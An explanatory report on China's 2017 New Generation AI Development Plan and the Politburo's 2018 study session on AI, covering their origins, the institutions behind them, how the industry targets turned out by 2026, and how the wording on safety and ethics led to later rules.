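# China's 2017 AI development plan and the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI

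## What the plan and the study session were

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, often called the AIDP in English, on 20 July 2017. The plan covers research, industry, regulation, public services and defence, and sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 goal is for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. On 31 October 2018, the Politburo, the leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chaired the session and gave a speech. It was the Politburo's first study session on AI, and the next was in April 2025, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

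The government issued the plan, and the Communist Party held the study session. In China the two are separate hierarchies, but many people hold posts in both.

### Government and Party

The State Council, headed by the premier, runs the state administration, and the ministries and provincial governments answer to it. The Party has a separate hierarchy. The Politburo, which had 25 members in 2018, is near the top, and its seven-member Standing Committee makes the most important decisions. Broadly, the Party sets the direction and the State Council turns it into assignments for ministries. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes AI policy this way, with the State Council sharing out the work "under direction of the Politburo".

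The Party and government leaderships overlap a great deal. In July 2017 Premier Li Keqiang sat on the Standing Committee, and Liu Yandong, the vice premier responsible for science, was a member of the Politburo. But the two leaderships change at different times. New Party leaders took up their posts in October 2017 and new government leaders in March 2018, as Murphy notes in *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The plan came out before these changes, and the study session took place after them. By then Liu Yandong had left the Politburo, and fifteen of its 25 members had not been members when the plan came out, according to the membership lists Gore (2020) compiled for *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*.

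Chinese officials pay close attention to which body has issued a document, because the body's rank decides who has to obey. The State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) as its Document No. 35 of that year. It addressed the covering notice to all provincial-level governments, all ministries and all institutions directly under the State Council, and instructed them to implement the plan carefully. A single ministry could not have given that order to other ministries or to provinces of equal rank. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning commission, had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, but the 2017 plan came from one level higher. The industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan in December 2017, and Triolo and Goodrich list Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and several other places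 that had published their own AI policies by early 2018.

### How the plan came about

Most of what is public about the plan's origin comes from Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after the plan was published. The State Council Information Office (2017) published the transcript. In July 2016 Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of China's national academies of science and engineering) proposed that the country launch a major AI research programme. The central leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided on a development plan and a large state research project.

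The Ministry of Science and Technology, the planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with other agencies, under Liu Yandong's direct leadership. The Academy had already done much of the groundwork. Several hundred experts from the two academies, research universities and AI companies took part. The Politburo Standing Committee and an executive meeting of the State Council both approved the draft. The process took about a year from proposal to publication.

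Li also explained that "new generation" AI in the plan's title mainly meant AI built on large amounts of data, rather than the older kind, in which experts wrote their knowledge into a program by hand. Li said the term also covered systems based on brain research, groups of people and machines working together over the internet, and autonomous systems such as smart factories and drones.

This is the science ministry's own version, and it leaves out any bargaining. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, think the ministry and the science bureaucracy around it were losing influence and used AI to stay relevant, which would explain why the plan ties AI to nearly every other major science programme. They also suspect that some passages are there "to soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. They had no access to the drafting, so they are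 inferring this from the text and from how such plans usually come about, though their account fits the text well. They do not conclude that the plan was empty, because drafting a document like this takes real political capital.

### The six parts and the bodies that were to carry them out

The plan has six parts, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) makes available in English (DigiChina is an American project that translates Chinese technology policy). Part I is an assessment of China's position, including its weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Part II contains the guiding principles and the dated goals. Part III, the longest, contains six tasks:

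- an open system for AI research and innovation
- an "intelligent economy"
- an "intelligent society", meaning AI in public services and public security
- closer exchange between military and civilian AI
- infrastructure such as networks, data platforms and supercomputers
- the large state research project

Officials called the research arrangement "1+N". The "1" was the new project on the theory and shared technologies of AI, and the "N" stood for existing programmes in neighbouring fields such as chips, robotics and brain science. The current five-year plan already listed fifteen major science projects running to 2030, and Li announced at the briefing that AI would be the sixteenth.

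Part IV covers money and other resources, with state funds meant to draw in private investment. Part V covers supporting measures: laws and ethical norms, tax incentives, technical standards, safety supervision, training for workers and science education for the public. Part VI covers organisation. Creemers and colleagues compared the whole plan to "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", with too little on how to reach them. That seems fair for most of the text, and it makes Part VI important, because whoever ran the plan would have to decide which of its many goals to put first.

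Part VI sets out three layers. At the top, an existing leading small group for science and technology reform (a body that coordinates policy across ministries) was to settle major questions. Below it, a new implementation office inside the science ministry was to handle daily work. The third layer is a new strategic advisory committee of experts. Murphy dates both new bodies to a meeting on 15 November 2017. Triolo and Goodrich date the office to September, but their table of documents dates its announcement to November. The State Council may have settled the matter in the autumn and the ministry may have made it public later.

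About fifteen ministries and commissions had seats in the office, and Triolo and Goodrich count three military organisations among the participants. The science ministry led, although it is fairly small, and it controlled most central government research funding. The planning commission had wide discretion to give grants to companies, and Triolo and Goodrich judged it just as influential.

The advisory committee had 27 members under Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Seventeen, counting Pan, were academicians, and five came from companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and Horizon Robotics. It is hard to tell how much the committee did. Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one further event that all its members attended after the founding meeting, in February 2019. Individual members could still matter. One member, the computer scientist Gao Wen, lectured to the Politburo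 in 2018.

### How a study session works

The Politburo usually holds ordinary meetings once a month to discuss policy proposals and check progress. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) distinguishes these from the collective study sessions, at which outside experts brief the members on one subject. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions in December 2002. *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) counts about eight sessions a year, typically on the same day as an ordinary meeting.

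Politburo members can propose a study session subject from their own policy area, and so can Party offices, leading small groups and policy institutes. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the list of subjects, and Gore and Hart think the general secretary has the final say. Xinhua, the official news agency, did not report who proposed AI.

Preparing a study session takes months. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) describes how, under Hu, the relevant ministries assembled a research team, chose the lecturers and had about three months to produce a text. Two Party offices checked and approved it. Two or three full rehearsals followed, at which officials corrected even the lecturer's volume and pace. Qin Yaqing, an expert on foreign affairs, recalled spending four months on a 45-minute lecture. If the three-month timetable still held in 2018, work on the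 AI lecture began around the end of July.

Study sessions usually take place in Huairen Hall, in the leadership compound in Beijing, around a large oval table with the lecturer facing the chairman. Under Hu, sessions lasted two hours, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks. Xi has kept this order, but there is now usually one lecturer instead of two, more of the lecturers are officials, and the closing speech is longer. Gore estimates from the published texts that one of Xi's speeches took 45 to 50 minutes and another close to half an hour.

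Xinhua then publishes a readout, or summary, of the meeting. Officials whose work involves the subject study the speech, and ministries sometimes cite it in later policies. Hart gives the example of a 2021 blockchain document that refers to Xi's speech at a 2019 session.

Lu thought learning was the smaller part of the study sessions' purpose, since Chinese leaders can call in an expert whenever they like. The other purposes Lu lists include setting an example of study, publicising new policies, building consensus among the leaders, spotting talent, improving the leaders' image and getting policies carried out. Staff of the Party's General Office, which oversees the sessions, had told reporters that the sessions mattered far more for carrying out policy than for making it. Lu also warned that the sessions are not designed to produce immediate policy results, and that their effects are indirect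 and hard to measure.

Gore goes further, arguing that sessions under Xi have become more a venue for signalling than for learning, at times a "political charade". But a past lecturer told China Daily (2007) that the leaders sometimes disagreed and that debates could be vigorous, and an education official believed that a 2006 lecture had helped increase support for poor rural students. Both accounts date from Hu's time, however, and reached the public through state media, so Gore's reading is the safer starting point for a session under Xi. Members may still have learned something, especially since the subject was technical and so many of them were new.

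### The session of 31 October 2018

The AI session was the ninth study session held by the Politburo that took office in October 2017. It covered the current state of AI and trends in its development. The same Politburo also held sessions on big data in December 2017, blockchain in 2019 and quantum technology in 2020, so AI was not unusual in getting its own session.

Gao Wen, the lecturer, was a professor at Peking University and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with a background in image processing and facial recognition. Gao also sat on the committee that advised the government on the plan, which is the clearest personal link between the plan and the session. If the usual procedure applied, Party offices had approved the text of the lecture in advance. For both reasons, the lecture is unlikely to have contradicted the plan. According to an anonymous 2025 essay in the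 newsletter ChinaTalk, the session "presumably served to clarify" how officials should interpret and implement the plan, which is plausible but a guess.

The guess is hard to check because the public record is thin. Xinhua's readout, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) renders in full, has only one sentence each on the lecture and the discussion. It reports that Gao explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions, and that the members listened carefully and discussed the relevant issues. Almost everything else is a summary of Xi's speech, which called for faster development of AI along with attention to its risks. There is no text of the lecture, no list of Gao's suggestions, and nothing on who spoke, what they asked or whether anyone disagreed. English-language state media reported even less. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, editor Graham Webster still describes the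 Xinhua report as the most extensive public account of the 2018 session.

These gaps are normal for study sessions, and the Party sometimes fills one later. In August 2020, it published Xi's speech at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics. The AI speech has since appeared in an official anthology of Xi's writings on science and technology, but apparently not in full. A guide to the anthology, reproduced in Sichuan University's *党支部学习参考资料* (a study pack for Party branches), labels the piece "main points" (要点), as it does the speeches on big data and quantum technology. Xi's speeches at sessions on innovation, intellectual property and the digital economy are labelled "main part" (主要部分), which suggests longer extracts from what he said.

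## The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and how they turned out

The plan sets its goals in three steps. Each step describes how good Chinese AI should be and includes two monetary targets, one for the core AI industry (businesses whose main product is AI) and one for the related industries that AI drives. The wording below follows DigiChina's translation.

| By | Technology | Industry | Core AI industry | Related industries |
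|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | In the leading group of countries; AI an important source of growth | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | At the high end of the global value chain; AI the main driver of industrial upgrading | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan |
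| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | World-leading competitiveness | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan |

Each date also has a milestone for laws and ethical norms.

The core targets imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. Reaching the 2020 target required much faster growth. The plan gives no starting figure, but Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017 from the market researcher iiMedia, which means the industry had to grow tenfold in three years. The targets for related industries imply growth of 38% a year from 2020 to 2025 and then only 15%, so the planners apparently expected AI to spread fastest through the rest of the economy in the early 2020s. They may not have calculated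 it that closely, since 1, 5 and 10 trillion are very round numbers.

### The core industry

The core AI industry passed its 2030 target in 2025 by either of two figures from the industry ministry. The minister, Li Lecheng, put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). An earlier figure from the ministry's annual work conference was more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Beijing Review's *A vision for AI development* (2026) also gives "more than 1 trillion yuan".

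The ministry had also announced that the 2025 target had been met three years early. In June 2022 the minister at the time, Xiao Yaqing, said the core industry had exceeded 400 billion yuan (Global Times, *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan*, 2022). Eight months later a ministry official gave a figure above 500 billion yuan (Global Times, *Nation’s AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year*, 2023).

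Whether China met the 2020 target is less clear. In September 2020 a vice minister, Wang Zhijun, said the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). It would have had to triple in a year to reach the target of 150 billion, so by this measure China very likely missed it. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, about twice the target, as Xinhua reported the following January. CAICT's reported growth of 15.1% implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure. Xinhua did not call CAICT's number "core", so the two figures probably measure different things.

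The ministry's figures are also hard to compare over time. They rose about eightfold in two and a half years, from 51 billion at the end of 2019 to over 400 billion in mid-2022. Some of that growth was surely real, but the ministry probably also widened its definition.

### Who counts as "core"

The recent totals are CAICT's estimates, which ministers then announce. In its yearly report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), CAICT calculated a total of more than 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24%, which implies roughly 730 billion for 2023. But Yan (2024) reported 578.4 billion for 2023 in *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*. Either somebody revised the figure upwards by about a quarter or the two counts cover different businesses.

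The definition seems to have stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives CAICT's breakdown for 2024 as 566.5 billion yuan from applications, 309.9 billion from infrastructure and 31.5 billion from models and software frameworks. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives each segment's share and growth rate for 2025. The two sets of numbers are consistent if the 2025 total was about 1.27 trillion yuan. In that case, infrastructure accounted for about half of the year's growth. Models and frameworks nearly tripled but made up only 7% of the industry.

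Applications made up 55% of the total, and TechNode reports that AI phones, computers and connected vehicles drove their growth in 2024. The total therefore depends a good deal on how much of the price of a phone or car counts as AI.

Other official bodies get very different totals:

- The body that runs China's internet registry, CNNIC, put the AI industry above 700 billion yuan in 2024, according to People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *China’s AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025).
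- The planning commission put the core sector at nearly 600 billion by April 2025, a third below CAICT's figure for the year before, as Xinhua's *Value of China's core AI industry nears 600 bln yuan* (2025) reported.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under the industry ministry, counted 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, describes its category as "core industries for smart economy".

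So two institutes under one ministry differ by a factor of four over something that both call core.

The plan's goals use the term "core AI industry" without defining it, and nine years later officials and statisticians are still working on a definition. CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a conference abstract from June 2026, proposes four categories: computing power services, data services, algorithmic models and intelligent terminals. Statisticians would count every firm in sectors that are wholly AI, then add AI producers identified in other sectors. So far they have made only pilot calculations for provinces.

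Even so, China seems to have met the 2025 target, because the lowest of these recent counts is well above 400 billion yuan. The claim that it has already met the 2030 target is weaker. If the planning commission's figure of 600 billion had grown by another 40%, it would still be short of a trillion.

### Related industries

China does not seem to have published an official total for related industries in 2020 or 2025, so nobody can say whether it met those two targets. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning commission, forecast that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026).

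That 10 trillion yuan is exactly the 2017 target, which is odd if the core industry really is five years ahead of schedule. The plan expected related industries to be ten times the size of the core in 2030. If the core grows by 20% a year from 1.2 trillion yuan, it will reach about 3 trillion in 2030, and related industries would be little more than three times its size. One explanation is that today's "core" includes phones, cars and other products that the planners of 2017 would have called related. The widest count of the "core", 4.77 trillion yuan, is close to the plan's 5 trillion for related industries in 2025, which fits this explanation but is far from proving it.

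### Where Chinese AI stands in 2026

The goals without numbers have to be judged by other evidence. China had already partly met the 2020 goal, to be in step with advanced levels, when the plan came out. The plan says China already led the world in voice and visual recognition. Since then, China has made more visible progress in AI models than in high-end chips, one of the weak points the plan lists.

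China's industry minister said in March 2026 that Chinese models had ranked first worldwide in downloads of open-source models over the previous year, according to Xinhua. This is good evidence that China met the 2025 goal of leading in some technologies, although downloads measure popularity rather than ability and leave out the models that companies keep closed. In its account of 2025, CAICT credits the Americans with the biggest advances in reasoning and describes Google's Gemini 3 as a new technical benchmark. It also notes that three very large Chinese models, from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Ant Group, brought no leap in ability like that of OpenAI's o1. Since this assessment comes from a Chinese government institute, China had probably not yet met the 2030 goal of being world-leading overall by the end of 2025.

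The goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theory" is harder to judge. The best candidate in CAICT's report is GRPO, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which a model produces several answers to a question and learns from how each compares with the rest. CAICT calls it the most widely used method for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in large models. GRPO has influenced the whole field, but it is a variant of an earlier method from OpenAI and closer to engineering than to the new theory the planners had in mind.

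The chip gap identified in 2017 remains. A government call for companies to take on AI projects, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, sets a 2027 target for Chinese training chips of at least 90% of the performance of leading foreign chips in half-precision arithmetic, the 16-bit format common in AI training. Officials would be unlikely to set that target if Chinese chips already met it, and foreign chips will have improved by 2027.

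CAICT is more upbeat about running finished models. It found that some Chinese chips ran DeepSeek's R1 model about as accurately as DeepSeek had reported for Nvidia's H800. That is useful for companies that want to deploy a model, but the test did not measure speed or cover training.

American export controls on advanced chips also limit how much computing power China can buy. In DigiChina's forum on the 2026–2030 five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that the controls are pushing the government to get more out of the hardware the country already has. China had 1,590 exaflops of computing power for AI in 2025, according to the industry ministry figures in China Daily (2026). That is a large total, but it does not show how much of the computing power comes from foreign chips. CAICT's survey of the largest computing clusters mentions gigawatt-scale projects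 or plans in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, and none in China.

Officials are most confident about the use of AI. On 3 November 2026 the planning commission said China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). It pointed to more than 10,000 advanced smart factories and over 8,000 local medical institutions with access to AI image diagnosis. These figures do not establish a lead without equivalents from other countries. By the end of 2025, a little over 30% of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, Xinhua reported. At that level of adoption, AI can hardly have been "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading, which was the plan's goal for 2025.

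### AI Plus and the newer targets

Since August 2025 the government's main AI programme has been AI Plus, which the State Council launched to spread AI through the economy and society. The council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* set targets for use rather than sales. New smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach an adoption rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

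These targets suit a country that has built an AI industry and now wants other industries to use AI. But they are no easier to check than the old ones, because a rate of 90% could refer to people, companies or devices. It is also unclear whether a person who asks a chatbot one question a month would count.

Ministries and local governments have added their own targets. Eight central bodies drew up MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which calls for a secure supply of key AI technologies by 2027. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target and adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030 for the core industries of the "smart economy". If other places adopt that category, comparison with the 2017 targets will become even harder.

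The 2026–2030 five-year plan continues AI Plus and places more emphasis on computing power. Schaefer describes a planned national network that would pool computing resources and send work wherever there is capacity. In its annual work report for 2026, the government also promises new projects for very large computing clusters.

The State Council does not appear to have withdrawn the 2017 goals. The core industry target has largely been met, at least by the ministry's count, and the planning commission has in effect renewed the target for related industries. China has not yet become the world's primary AI innovation centre. The AI Plus targets probably matter more, though, to an official deciding what to do this year.

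### What lay behind the growth

In July 2026, China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026) recalled the 2017 plan and the 2018 study session, then reported the 1.2 trillion yuan figure. The article says this "sustained strategic focus has been accompanied by rapid industrial growth". Because the figures only total the industry's sales, they do not show how much of the growth came from the plan or the session and how much came from private investment or the worldwide AI boom.

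The timing suggests that the boom explains much of the recent growth. At the start of 2021 the market researcher iResearch expected China's AI industry to exceed 450 billion yuan by 2025, according to Xinhua, which was close to the plan's target. The industry then far outgrew both figures. By CAICT's figures, its growth rate rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, eight years after the plan. Companies elsewhere were also spending heavily. CAICT cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that eleven large cloud companies worldwide would raise their capital spending by 56% in 2025.

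The boom cannot explain all of the reported growth, because the ministry announced that the industry had passed 400 billion yuan five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Either the industry was already growing fast or the ministry had widened its count. State support may well have helped in those years, but so may the large Chinese internet companies, which had their own reasons to invest. Estimating the plan's effect would require some idea of how the industry would have grown without it. The study session's effect is even harder to estimate, because the session came only fifteen months after the plan and no consistent official series covers the years before and after it.

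## What the session took from the plan, and the words on safety and ethics

Xi's speech at the 2018 session repeats whole phrases from the 2017 plan, although Xinhua's readout does not name the plan. English readers can easily miss the overlap because the translators chose different words for the same Chinese terms. For example, DigiChina translates one term as "swarm intelligence" in the plan and "group intelligence" in the readout. The match is much clearer in Chinese, where readers can compare the plan with long excerpts from the speech in a 2023 study compilation from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院).

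| Subject | Plan (2017) | Xi's speech (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What drives AI | Mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, brain science, and strong economic and social demand | The same five technologies in the same order, without the demand |
| AI's "new characteristics" | Deep learning, cross-domain integration, human-machine collaboration, open swarm intelligence, autonomous control | Identical |
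| Breakthroughs wanted | "Transformative and disruptive" ones in theory, methods, tools and systems | Almost identical |
| The intelligent economy | Data-driven, collaborative between humans and machines, cross-sector, jointly created and shared | Identical |
| Infrastructure | To suit the intelligent economy, the intelligent society and national defence | The same sentence without national defence |
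| Law and ethics | Research on legal, ethical and social issues; a framework of laws and ethics for AI's healthy development | Almost identical, with "systems and institutions" added |

This cannot be coincidence, but Xi's speechwriters may not have copied from the plan itself. Vice Minister Li Meng gave reporters nearly the same list of technologies and characteristics in July 2017, and Xi used it again in a letter to an AI conference in May 2019. By then it was the standard official description of AI, and its vocabulary seems to have come from the plan.

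### What Xi added and left out

Xi wanted China to ensure that critical and core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". The plan had also treated China's technical gaps as a problem, but it made open source and sharing one of its four basic principles. It also invited foreign companies to open research centres in China and encouraged Chinese companies to buy firms abroad. The readout includes none of these openness measures.

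The new emphasis extended beyond AI. Xi told a Party commission in July 2018 that China must keep the initiative in science and technology in its own hands, according to a compilation by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He made the same point about innovation at the appliance maker Gree, nine days before the AI session.

The economic language had changed too, though the idea was much the same. The plan described an economy entering a "new normal", the official phrase for slower growth. Xi spoke of a shift from high-speed to "high-quality" growth, a phrase from the Party congress of October 2017, and wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy.

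Xi gave people's livelihoods more prominence than the plan did. The plan's section on public services concentrates on education, health and care for the elderly. Xi's list also included sport, housing, help for disabled people and domestic service. Xi told officials at all levels to study the frontiers of science and the characteristics of AI, then to coordinate better and increase policy support. The plan includes training for workers and programming lessons for schoolchildren, but no such order to officials. Xi ended the later sessions on blockchain and quantum technology with similar instructions, so the order was probably a standard ending.

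The readout also omits the plan's three target dates, its financial targets and military-civilian integration, which was one of the plan's six tasks. Dates and figures belong in a government plan more than in a leader's speech, so their absence means little. The military omission is more interesting, because the readout kept the infrastructure sentence shown in the table and removed only its reference to defence. Xi or the speechwriters may have wanted to avoid alarming foreign readers, or may have kept the subject for a less public meeting, but the published record does not show the reason.

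### Safety and ethics in the plan

The plan's main statement on risk, a paragraph in Part I on the "uncertainties" of AI, lists four dangers: changes in the structure of employment, damage to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. The plan calls for "forward-looking prevention" to minimize risk, and for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

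The measures are in two sections of Part V. The section on law and ethics includes:

- research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security
- a system for tracing decisions and holding people accountable
- early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots
- a code of conduct for people who design AI products
- assessment of AI's potential harms and benefits, and plans for emergencies

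This section of the plan includes the study of "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a problem for all countries. The plan does not explain the term. *Yihua* is the Chinese word for alienation in the Marxist sense, in which something people have made comes to have power over them. The phrase therefore probably refers to robots escaping human control, which would be the closest the plan comes to what English-speaking researchers call loss of control. It appears alongside "safety supervision" in half a sentence, and nothing more specific follows.

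The section on security supervision begins with AI's effects on national security and state secrets. It then makes jobs the near-term priority for risk assessment and social ethics the long-term one. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise how AI was used, from the design of an algorithm to its results. The plan proposes tougher penalties for data abuse and privacy violations, and tests of a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand its workings). Some of this was ambitious for 2017, but neither section names a body to do the work.

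By a rough count, these two sections make up 4% of the English translation, or nearly 5% with the paragraph on uncertainties. That slightly understates the attention to risk, because related items are scattered elsewhere, such as a platform for testing the security of algorithms and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Still, the material on risk is a small part of the plan, and some of it served growth. The rules for self-driving vehicles, for instance, were to lay a legal foundation for "the rapid application of new technology".

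Li Meng's answers at the State Council Information Office briefing help explain the priorities. A reporter raised the controversy over a Baidu self-driving car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road and asked how the government would handle AI's challenges. Li conceded some uncertainty but thought AI's effects on the economy and society were controllable overall. On jobs, Li argued that machines had displaced craft workers before, and that in the long run technology had created far more jobs than it destroyed. Li saw the government's task as forecasting the changes and adjusting training to match.

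Li also told reporters that "strong AI", close to human intelligence, would need a breakthrough in brain science, and that the general international view was that it would arrive around 2050. A government that believed this would have had little reason to treat control of such systems as urgent. The assumption about brain science has held up poorly, since today's most capable systems came mainly from training on huge amounts of data.

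### What Xi told the Politburo about risk

DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout has two sentences on risk, near the end of a long paragraph on livelihoods and public services. In the first, Xi called for analyzing and preventing potential risks, protecting the people's interests and national security, and ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The second repeats the plan's call for research on legal, ethical and social issues. The two sentences make up about 6% of the translation, a slightly larger share than risk had in the plan, but they give far less detail.

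The readout is incomplete, however. Excerpts published by the Chinese Academy of Sciences contain two paragraphs on risk, roughly three times as long as the readout's two sentences. Xi called AI a "double-edged sword" and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing for humanity. He also admitted that Chinese research on AI safety was relatively weak and that policy and law were lagging.

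Most of the rest comes from the plan. Xi listed the same four dangers as the plan, starting with jobs, in almost the same words. His proposals to assess AI's effects on national security and secrecy and to build an early-warning system match the opening of the plan's section on security supervision nearly word for word. His main change was to ask for faster work on the supervision system.

So the Politburo heard more about risk than Xinhua told the public. The excerpts come from an official compilation whose editors may have changed the text, but they had no obvious reason to add the mention of Hawking later. Xinhua may have left out the passage because it was an awkward admission in a speech meant to encourage officials. Xi had already raised the subject in public. Six weeks before the session, in an open letter to an AI conference in Shanghai, he listed law, security, employment, ethics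 and governance as new issues for countries to tackle together, according to China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018).

### "Safe" or "secure"

The phrase 安全、可靠、可控 appears in the plan and in the readouts of the 2018 and 2025 sessions. Its first word, *anquan*, can mean either "safe" or "secure". Translators have used "safe" for the plan, "secure" for the 2018 readout and "safety" for the 2025 one, so an English reader could infer a change of policy even though the Chinese wording is the same. In a note to DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, the editor explains that no English word fits every context.

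The choice matters because "AI safety" in English usually means preventing accidents, harmful behaviour or loss of control, while "security" suggests protection from attackers and threats to the state. The plan uses *anquan* for both. Its section on *anquan* supervision starts with state secrets and goes on to jobs, ethics and the testing of AI products. Xi's sentence likewise put national security next to the people's interests. Reading the phrase as a commitment to AI safety in the English sense would be a mistake, though it could include that meaning.

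### From the wording to actual rules

The language on safety and ethics can be read as secondary and formulaic, because it took up little space, came late in both texts and repeated the same phrases. It can also be read as the start of China's later rules on AI. These readings can be tested against the plan's milestones. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms, with policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks. By 2030 the system was to be more complete.

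China met the 2020 milestone for ethics. The office that ran the plan set up a national committee on AI governance, which published *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI* in June 2019. Its eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness, inclusiveness, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and "agile governance". They are not binding, but they come directly from the plan. The best early example of regulation "in some areas" is the national rules for testing self-driving vehicles on public roads, which ministries issued in April 2018.

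The same committee issued more detailed ethical norms in 2021, under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. These norms are much more concrete than "robot alienation", though they are still not law.

The session's own contribution is harder to identify, since the plan had already called for ethical norms. But Xi returned to the subject in January 2019, at a meeting of provincial and ministerial leaders on preventing major risks. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' compilation, he called for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving vehicles, drones, service robots and medical diagnosis. The plan had singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots for early rules. This follow-up is some evidence that the 2018 passage was not merely formulaic. The compilation's excerpts from later sessions also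 suggest this. Those from the 2019 session on blockchain include a passage on regulation and security risks, but those from the 2020 session on quantum technology do not, so Xi's speechwriters evidently did not attach such a passage to every new technology.

The result for the plan's 2025 milestone is mixed. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. This looks like the "security assessment" in the milestone. But the internet regulator led the work, with the science ministry only one of six other signatories, and the measures came soon after ChatGPT. Concern about what chatbots might tell the public probably mattered more than a target from 2017.

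In October 2025 the national legislature added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. They took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the target year ended. *A vision for AI development*, published in September 2026, presents the revised law and AI ethics review rules from ten government departments as a shift from "tolerant experimentation to regulated operation". Courts have also applied existing law to AI, for example in Beijing cases over the commercial use of AI copies of people's voices. The article's survey of legislation mentions no general AI law, and China does not appear to have one yet, although the State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

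China can fairly claim an "initial" system of laws and norms, but this does not show that it can control AI's risks. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote in DigiChina's forum in 2025 that existing rules mainly covered political content, privacy and bias. They added that standards bodies and security experts increasingly discussed more advanced risks, including existential ones.

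The second reading is therefore well supported for ethics, where the documents can be traced to the plan's own office. The plan also gave officials a mandate and the terms for writing binding rules, but later events probably had more influence on what they wrote.

### The 2025 session

The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Its official topic was the "development and supervision" of AI, in CSET's translation, whereas the 2018 topic had been AI's current state and trends. The lecturer in 2025 was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition.

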